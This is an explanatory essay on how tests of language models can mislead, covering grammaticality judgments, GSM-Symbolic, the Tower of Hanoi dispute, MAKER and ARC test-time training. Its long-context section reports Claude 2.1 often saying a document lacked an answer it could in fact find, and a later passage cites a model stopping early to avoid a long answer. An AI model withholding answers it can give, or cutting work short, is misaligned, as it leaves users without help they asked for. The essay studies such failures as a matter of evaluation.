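Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. The complaint is reasonable for the minimal pairs, because people judged one sentence at a time and had to set their own threshold for calling it grammatical, while the probability comparison only ranks two sentences. It has less force against the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were given the same instructions as the people. Dentella and colleagues had already argued that if fluent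 output counts as evidence that a model knows grammar, poor judgments should count as evidence against it.

The two sides measure different abilities. Comparing probabilities tests whether the rule affects the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, while asking the model tests whether it can report on this. The probability comparisons overturn the claim that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are insensitive to grammatical violations, since the weights were the same and only the measurement changed. The narrower finding that these models judge sentences poorly held up under a second prompt. GPT-4's success refutes only the broader idea that language models in general can't make these judgments.

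### Answers that a model holds back

A model can also fail by declining to give an answer it is able to give. In November 2023, the independent tester Greg Kamradt put a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park) into a long collection of essays on other subjects, then asked Claude 2.1 about it. The model, which Anthropic had advertised as able to take in 200,000 tokens at once, often replied that the text didn't contain the answer.

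Anthropic responded in December with a note called *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. The company repeated the test but began Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which raised the score from 27% to 98% with the same weights. Anthropic said it had trained Claude 2.1 to avoid unsupported claims, and that this made the model less likely to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place.

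The added words contain no information about San Francisco, so Claude must have been able to find the sentence without them. But they presuppose that a relevant sentence exists. A fair test of the new prompt would therefore include documents without one, to measure how often Claude presents an irrelevant sentence as the answer. The gain wasn't limited to planted sentences, since Anthropic also reported 90% to 95% accuracy with the prompt on a sentence that belonged in its document.

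In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in GPT-4. They gave several models and 1,907 people a set of psychological tests about what others think and intend, running each test in 15 separate sessions per model. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of the tests but did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact.

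In one of the stories, Jill has just bought and hung new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 could recognize that the remark was hurtful, but it tended to answer this question by saying that the story didn't give enough information, which is strictly true.

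Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 chose correctly every time. It had been able to draw the inference but had avoided stating it as fact.

This question has only two options, and the right one for every faux pas is that the speaker didn't know, so a model could pass by always choosing it. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote other versions of the stories, including some that suggested the speaker did know, and GPT-4's answers changed with the story. Meta's LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original test, but the new versions suggested it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, so the scoring rule that had underestimated GPT-4 had also overestimated LLaMA2.

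### Do large models lose because they write too much?

In the preprint *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models, with up to 10 billion weights, did better than large ones, with 70 billion or more, on 115 of the problems (7.7%). Hakim proposes that writing too much obscures large models' ability by introducing errors along the way.

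To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with a prompt that demanded a brief answer. The large models' scores rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' scores fell by about three points from 84.4%, reducing the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the benchmarks, which Hakim takes as proof that they have superior "latent" capabilities.

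The large models gave more correct answers under the brief prompt with the same weights, but that prompt changed the requested answer format as well as the length. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt consisted of the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer", with no instruction to give a letter. The parser nevertheless scored a reply as wrong if it found no letter. The brief prompt included the instruction to give "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". A large model that explained the right answer in a paragraph could therefore be marked wrong under the ordinary prompt and right under the brief one without having reasoned any better.

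The results for the individual benchmarks fit this explanation. The last two columns show the small models' lead in percentage points, and a negative number means the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems | Ordinary prompt states the form of the answer | Lead, ordinary prompt | Lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | No | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | No | 56.0 | 21.6 |
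| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | No | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | No | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | Yes | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Brevity narrowed the gap on every benchmark except BoolQ. BoolQ's ordinary prompt already told the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", which may explain the exception. Hakim instead argues that elaboration is useful on BoolQ because the model has to combine several sentences of a passage. Both explanations are possible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

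Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen replies by hand and found that the parser had read 98.5% of them correctly. But if the sample came from all the problems, only about 15 of those replies would be to the 115 problems in question. Each reply also had a limit of 512 tokens, and a limit of this kind had already mattered in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It probably cut off few answers here, since the large models' median reply was 197 tokens.

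Another difficulty is that Hakim picked these 115 problems because the large models had done badly on them. Almost any new prompt will change some of a model's answers, and where most answers are wrong, most changes that affect the score will raise it. Hakim didn't test a second new prompt that leaves answer length alone, or try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where shorter answers might have lowered the large models' scores. Hakim acknowledges that the four large models were chosen partly because they strongly tended to write too much, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

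The reversals are also small. The large models' lead on GSM8K equals one problem out of 13, and their lead on MMLU-STEM is less than two problems out of 11. The grouping by size is unclear too. The preprint mentions 11 models with at least 70 billion weights, but its full list has only four, and one of the "large" models in the experiment has 32 billion.

The prompt therefore caused some of the large models' losses on these problems, but the evidence that it did so through overlong reasoning is weak. Reading the long replies to the ordinary prompt would help settle this by showing how many contained the right answer but not the letter the parser needed.

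## Which failures came from faults in the test?

A test can also be faulty because of its questions, which may have two defensible answers or none. Researchers at Apple published two widely discussed negative results about language models, one in October 2024 and one in June 2025. Critics of the first blamed ambiguous questions, and critics of the second pointed out that some of its puzzles had no solution.

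### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K, the 2021 set of school problems, has been public long enough that models may have seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates whose names and numbers can change while the solution steps stay the same. Each template has conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and reviewed ten versions of each template by hand. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt.

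Each question in another collection, GSM-NoOp, contains an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

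Mirzadeh and colleagues make three claims:

1. A model's score varies noticeably from set to set, although only names and numbers differ.
2. Scores fall when the numbers in a question change.
3. One irrelevant clause lowers scores by up to 65 points, which suggests that models match questions to solutions from their training text and don't really reason.

These are some of the scores, in percent. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 are small open-weight models from Google and Microsoft, and o1-preview is an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

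| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

### How much of the variation is luck?

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. That sounds like a lot, but a score on 100 questions always depends partly on luck. If the model had the same 79.1% chance on every question, the standard deviation of its score would be

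√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1 points

and the actual figure is 3.0. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 2.2 points, against an actual 1.9. The scores therefore vary slightly less than luck alone would produce, presumably because the model nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong.

The second claim is based on comparing the 50 new scores with the score on the original questions, which was relatively high for 21 of the 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) object that the original 100 questions are also a sample, so the score on them is subject to chance too. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant if the original questions are treated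 as a sample.

Luck could still explain why 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions. They all answered the same 100 questions, so if the original numbers happened to be easy, every model would benefit. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. But if a solution has four equations and any error makes it wrong, 95.7% of solutions would be correct at the first rate and 93.4% at the second, which would account for about two of the eight points the model lost.

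*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reexamines the issue with 20 open-weight models and a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by question. It concludes that the reported drops are often statistically weak and come partly from biases in the data, but it also identifies some specific ways models fail.

The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about what reasoning should look like. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that someone who understands a school problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so they expect almost no variation when the names change. Gemma 2 9B doesn't meet this standard, because it solved some of the original questions but failed versions in which only the names had changed. That part of the first claim stands as a finding about reliability. The finding would be stronger with error rates for people, who also make slips, but Mirzadeh and colleagues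 only state their belief that people very rarely slip on such problems.

### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The third claim was the one people remembered, and a 32-point drop is far too large to be luck. The objection is that a sensible reader might also have used the extra information.

The paper's own examples differ in this respect. In one, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total, and prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what he should pay now, o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the model has to work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. Their answer is hard to fault, since the donation is worded as a condition.

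In March 2026, other researchers reran the test on the version of GPT-4o current when the paper came out, and on two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers needed new clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 questions, guided by the three published examples, and 945 were usable. With these clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study.

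They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It rated only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant. On those questions, the models scored 0 to 2 points lower than they did without an added clause, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

One clause that passed the audit states that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of children in the problem. Another clause, which failed, states that three of Qasim's baskets turned out on review to be worth two points each instead of three. If the question asks for Qasim's points, a careful solver will subtract three, so an answer key computed without the clause is wrong.

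The audit's new clauses may differ from Apple's, although a nearly identical drop suggests that they are similar. The audit also used only 117 questions. For a model that scores about 95%, that gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the rerun could easily have missed a real drop of three or four points, but not one of 32.

A second auditor, Claude Opus, often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

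κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two auditors, Claude and GPT-5.5, was poor, with a kappa of 0.32. But if this figure measures agreement on whether to keep or reject each clause, much of the disagreement is about strictness, since GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude kept 36%. They would have agreed on about 61% of the clauses if they had chosen at random at those rates, and a kappa of 0.32 means they agreed on about 73%. Claude must then have kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero with Claude's larger selection, which makes it less likely that the result depends on a handful of very easy questions.

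The more serious worry is that rejecting 88% of the clauses removed the difficult cases along with the unfair ones. If a clause leads one language model to subtract unnecessarily, another may well classify it as ambiguous. The write-up of the rerun defends models that leave out unusually small fruit, on the grounds that nobody would mention the size without a reason. This goes too far, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones count. Neither study reports having people answer the same questions, which would be the obvious check.

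One of Apple's experiments also suggests that ambiguity isn't the full explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp questions in the prompt, each with a solution that ignores the extra clause. These examples should have made it clear that the clause was to be ignored, yet Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These small models seem to have had a real weakness, and the rerun didn't include them.

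Both studies found that GPT-4o often uses information that the questioner meant it to ignore. The inference that it can't tell relevant from irrelevant information is much weaker, because the same model, with unchanged weights, did so when the clause was clearly irrelevant. The rerun's result for the two Claude models is evidence against extending that inference to later models, at least on problems of this type, though strong models still fail on some other altered problems.

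### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. The smallest number of moves for N disks is therefore

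M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. They chose puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list, so a single illegal move meant failure. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each size.

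Claude was nearly perfect with five disks but almost never succeeded with eight or more. Accuracy also fell to about zero beyond a certain size for the other models and puzzles. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Adding the solution method to the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

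The best-known reply is by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the models ran into limits on the length of their output. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the final list alone needs this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
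| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million | No |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't have listed the moves for 13 or more disks, so their failures at those sizes aren't evidence about their reasoning. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt also told them to write out the complete list while exploring solutions, and two such lists exceed their 64,000-token limit. By the same estimate, a model allowed 100,000 tokens could list the moves for 13 disks but not 14. In a November 2025 revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks.

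But the collapse came at about eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain this by assuming that models write out the whole list again after each step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the limit at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation, along with a mistake about the number of tokens per move, and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the corrected limit of 12 or 13 disks.

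Lawsen now suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model stops to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some failures, but stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around the 40th of the 255 needed for eight disks. They also kept only answers in the requested format, which should have excluded many of the abbreviated ones.

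#### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that the trials were too few for good statistics.

A program like this needs little more than the formula above turned into instructions, and Shojaee and colleagues note that models have probably seen it in training. Writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out the method for hundreds of moves, as the original test required. The two results are consistent. If the models already knew the method, putting it in the prompt could hardly have helped, and their difficulty must have been in carrying it out.

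### River crossings with no solution

The clearest fault was in another puzzle, in which several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. Shojaee and colleagues originally included the impossible sizes and scored every answer to them as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle had no solution would still have failed.

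"The Illusion of Thinking" has since dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The revised paper says that a larger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure" at those sizes, but this only indirectly acknowledges that the puzzles can't be solved with the boat used in the test. The paper also has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the unsolvable puzzles. Most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake at the fourth crossing.

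Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes 197 trips, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the model can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works.

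The result shows that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, and that a 2025 reasoning model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row. It doesn't refute the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, because it came from a different model. The paper's discussion also mistakenly describes crossings with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as easier than those with five, although by the paper's own rule they are impossible.

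### Do small slips explain the collapse?

Solving a tower requires every move to be correct, so small error rates compound, as they did with carries in long sums. With an error rate of 1% per move, a model would solve 73% of towers with five disks (0.99³¹), 8% with eight and practically none with ten. Its performance would therefore seem to collapse as disks were added, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

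Shojaee and colleagues replied to a version of this objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It still failed with eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the towers at temperature 1. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can still give a wrong move the highest probability, and at temperature 0 it would then choose that move.

Their other data are better evidence against a constant error rate. If the first mistake in an eight-disk tower comes at about the 40th move, the error rate is about 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would solve fewer than half of the five-disk towers, but it solved nearly all of them. Its moves must have become less accurate as the puzzle grew.

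Splitting the task into shorter pieces is one way to test whether the output limit caused the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this until the model finished the tower or made an error. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and had trouble with as few as four disks. They rarely broke the rules but moved disks back and forth without making progress. These failures are good evidence that the output limit wasn't the main problem, since no single answer had to be long.

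### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model. Their system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. A program gives the model the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and asks for one move and the position that results from it.
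2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It repeats the request until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It takes the winning answer as the starting point for the next request.

*LEAD* (2026), a later paper on the same puzzle, explains that asking for one step at a time keeps old mistakes and clutter from accumulating in the model's text, because the model never sees the earlier moves. When Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move separately, they found that the error rate per move hardly changed with the number of disks. This suggests that the growing text, more than the size of the tower, had made Claude and the other models less accurate, although the models and prompts were different.

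Voting does the rest. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), then an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, about the rate measured for short answers, the chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves is effectively zero without voting. The chance rises to about 35% if an answer must lead by two votes to win, and to 99.9% if it must lead by three. These figures assume that errors are independent, which isn't quite true. One move needed 18 rounds of requests before an answer won.

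MAKER succeeded where the step-by-step test with Gemini had failed, probably for at least two reasons. MAKER can outvote a wrong answer, whereas one wrong move ended Gemini's attempt. It also included the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply a rule to the current position. The strategy isn't unusual, since Meyerson and colleagues report that it's the one models suggest most often when they aren't given one.

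The narrow claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* still holds. The reasoning models it tested couldn't reliably write out the Tower of Hanoi moves for eight or more disks in one answer, even though the answer would have fit within the output limit and the prompt included the method. MAKER used a different model, prompt and resources, so its success doesn't overturn that finding, and whether that success counts as the model's own is a separate dispute. But MAKER does refute the broader idea that systems built on language models can't carry out long, exact procedures.

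Tests of a handful of models from one year were never strong evidence that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. The best newer models can do other long calculations in a single answer, such as most of the 1,000-digit sums in Mohsenvand's test.

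## How did models that failed abstraction puzzles come to solve them?

In the Tower of Hanoi, models knew the method and slipped while carrying it out. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, are hard for a different reason. Each has its own rule, and the solver has to work it out from a few examples. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which 0 is an empty cell and every other digit is a color:

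```
             input      output
example A    2 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 3      0 0 0
             0 0 0      2 0 3

example B    0 4 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             5 0 0      5 4 0

example C    1 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 6      1 0 0
             1 0 0      1 0 6

test         0 7 0      ?
             0 7 8
             0 0 0
```

Colored cells fall to the bottom of their column, so the rows of the missing grid are 0 0 0, 0 7 0 and 0 7 8. Real ARC puzzles usually have two to seven examples and one to three test grids. Each grid has up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors. The rules can involve reflecting shapes, counting them or finding a path. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

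### What Chollet wanted to measure

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that he defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, including skills that nobody designed or trained the system for. A test of this has to consist of problems that nobody can prepare for. People therefore wrote each puzzle with its own logic, and solving one takes no language and only what small children know about objects, shapes and counting.

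ARC has 800 public puzzles, half for training and half for evaluation, and 200 hidden ones. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average person scores about 60% on the public evaluation puzzles.

Language models did much worse. GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation puzzles when testers prompted it directly. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 9% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%. The two models solved 5% and 14% of the "semi-private" puzzles, which testers send to companies' models but don't publish. Neural networks in general had done poorly on ARC. In the first competition, in 2020, no entry that used them scored above 1%, while the winner got about 20% with a program that blindly tried combinations of hand-written operations.

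Chollet and colleagues drew a general conclusion from these failures. In their view, a model whose weights stay fixed can only relate a new situation to ones from its training, which makes it "impossible" for the model to grasp an entirely new puzzle. They reported that no system of this kind that predicts the grid directly had scored above 11%. (Their own leaderboard has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private puzzles, so the 11% presumably refers to the private ones.)

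### Two thousand programs per puzzle

In mid-2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, got a far better score from GPT-4o without changing its weights. He didn't ask it for the missing grid. His system worked roughly like this:

1. The prompt shows GPT-4o the puzzle's examples and asks for a Python program that turns each input into its output.
2. GPT-4o writes many such programs, 2,048 per puzzle according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run ARC competitions.
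3. A computer runs every program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
4. GPT-4o revises the most promising of the programs that failed.
5. The system picks programs by how well they reproduce the examples and runs them on the test input to get its answers.

This system solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles and 42% of the public ones, compared with 5% and 9% for GPT-4o prompted directly.

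Large numbers help because a single correct program is enough. If each program is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

when the attempts are independent. With p at one in a thousand, 2,048 programs contain a correct one 87% of the time. Sampling 2,048 *grids* would be much less useful, because nothing in the puzzle shows which grid is right, whereas a program can fail on the examples and drop out. The check isn't perfect. In the falling-cells puzzle, a program that assumes each column contains only one color would pass all three examples, but it would go wrong on a test grid with two colors in the same column.

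Chollet and colleagues estimate that a system like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which is nearly 50,000 times as many programs for twice the score. They conclude that a score now reflects both the method and its computing budget.

It is less clear how much of the 43% is due to GPT-4o itself. Blind search without any language model had reached 40% on the private puzzles by 2024, so a large search can do a lot by itself. But those searches combine operations that people wrote specifically for ARC, while GPT-4o wrote in a general programming language. In such a language, 2,048 random programs would almost certainly solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have had a fair idea of many of the rules. As with the software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo found with Naptime's tools, the result shows what the model can do with a lot of added help.

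### Training on the puzzle itself

The other advance of 2024, test-time training, changes the model's weights separately for each puzzle. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had begun using it on ARC in 2023. Their team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% on the private puzzles in the 2024 competition but kept its code secret. The prize therefore went to the ARChitects, who used the same technique and scored 53.5%.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of the technique matter. They used Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which receive each grid as rows of digits. A puzzle contains only about three examples, far too few for ordinary training, so their method creates more from them, as the falling-cells puzzle illustrates.

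#### Building the practice set

The method first turns the examples into new puzzles by hiding one output at a time:

| Practice puzzle | Solved examples | Grid to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | Output of A |
| 2 | A and C | Output of B |
| 3 | A and B | Output of C |

The answers to these practice puzzles are known, because the original puzzle contains them. The method never uses the answer to the test grid. It also adds two copies of each practice puzzle with the examples in random order, which brings the number to nine. (With only two solved examples, some of the copies will be identical.)

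Next come the transformations. The method applies a rotation, a flip, an enlargement or some other change to every grid in a practice puzzle, and then shuffles the colors. A quarter turn clockwise, for instance, changes example A into this:

```
0 0 2      2 0 0
0 0 0  →   0 0 0
0 3 0      3 0 0
```

In the turned puzzle, the cells "fall" to the left. That's a different rule, but it applies to every grid, so the puzzle still has a consistent solution. Recoloring doesn't change the rule and shows only that it works for other colors too. Akyürek and colleagues list 20 transformations, so the nine practice puzzles can grow to 9 × 21 = 189, including the originals. They cap the set at 250, which a puzzle with four examples would just exceed.

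#### The loss and the adapter

Training then adjusts the model to make the correct grids more probable. Write x for an input grid and y for an output grid. For a practice puzzle with two solved examples and a third pair to predict, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) − log P(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

The first term is for the second example, which the model should be able to predict once it has the first example. The second term is for the hidden grid. There is no term for y₁, because nothing before it reveals the rule. Training adds up this loss over all the practice puzzles and goes through them twice.

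The model's original weights stay frozen during this training. All the changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the computer adds to the weights. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with m rows and n columns, the adapted model uses

W + c × B × A

where c is a fixed scaling factor, B has m rows and 128 columns, and A has 128 rows and n columns. Training changes only A and B. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, they contain about a million numbers, against nearly 17 million in W. After the model has answered the puzzle, the system throws the adapter away and starts again from the original weights.

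#### Voting across rotated copies

Finally, the adapted model answers the real puzzle several times at temperature 0, in its original form and in rotated and flipped versions, with the examples in different orders. The system returns each answer to the original orientation and votes in two rounds. The first round keeps the three most frequent answers from each rotation or flip. The second chooses the two most frequent answers overall, which become the two attempts that ARC allows.

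For 100 puzzles, training and answering take about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or seven minutes per puzzle.

### What test-time training added

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 public evaluation puzzles, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| One adapter for all the puzzles | 22 |
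| Each example on its own, with no solved examples before it | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |

The full method raised the score from about 6% to 36%. Without the transformations, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, a larger drop than any other omission caused. With one adapter for all the puzzles, it solved seven fewer. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training on different puzzles may pull a shared adapter in conflicting directions, since ARC puzzles all have similar formats.

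Test-time training and voting together raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. Training alone contributed less than the full 29 points. With the same procedure, a model that another team, BARC, had prepared for ARC scored 53.0%.

BARC also included a program-writing system much like Greenblatt's. Combining it with the 53.0% model gave 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table), slightly above the average person's score. On the semi-private puzzles, the combined system scored only 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues think those puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that Llama may have seen the public puzzles in pretraining, which would be another reason for a drop.

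Many puzzles that had seemed to require an explicit program could be solved by predicting grids, which bears on whether predicting grids and writing programs are different abilities. BARC's grid-predicting model originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that its program writer solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' procedure, it solved 73.5% of them.

### How much came from earlier training?

The 1-billion-weight model that solved 5 of the 80 puzzles was not an ordinary Llama. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on synthetic puzzles in the style of ARC. Some came from programs that produce endless new grids for each of the 400 public training puzzles. Others came from 6,426 puzzle generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. (The machine-written puzzles didn't help. A model fine-tuned without them did better after test-time training.)

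This preparation accounts for much of the result. With fine-tuning alone, the 8-billion-weight model solved 36% of the 80 puzzles, matching the small model after test-time training. The larger model's 18.3% on the full set is oddly low by comparison. The 80 puzzles are split equally among four levels of difficulty, which may have suited the model. Partial credit can't explain the difference, because only the full-set score includes it.

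The same paper also reports a test on a model that had not been fine-tuned on similar tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of difficult tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues used, an ordinary Llama with 8 billion weights scored 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt and 57.8% after training briefly on those examples. Test-time training can therefore improve a model without such fine-tuning, though the gain here was 7 points, not 29. It also lowered accuracy on some tasks. On judging whether a logical expression is true or false, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because that task requires step-by-step calculation more than pattern recognition.

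#### Small networks with no language

Nobody outside Meta can check how many ARC-like puzzles were in Llama's pretraining text. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, avoided this problem by training two small networks, neither of them a language model, from scratch. VARC, with 18 million weights, treats a grid as an image, and TRM, with 7 million, repeatedly improves its answer.

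They measured the amount of training as the number of example pairs the network sees:

B = D × V × P

Here D is the number of original examples, V is the number of versions of each (the original plus its rotated, flipped or recolored copies) and P is the number of times the network sees each version. For a puzzle with three examples, the smaller test-time budget was 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 pairs and the larger was about 300,000. For each network, the experiments covered 20 combinations of test-time budget and amount of pretraining on ARC's public training puzzles, including no pretraining.

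| Network | Best score without pretraining (%) | Best score with pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| TRM | 19.6 | 37.5 |

VARC solved more than a third of the evaluation puzzles after training only on each puzzle's own examples and copies of them. Pretraining nearly doubled TRM's best score. The larger test-time budget raised both networks' scores in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points, but took more than ten times as much computation. Tripling the pretraining raised TRM's score in every comparison but VARC's in only half.

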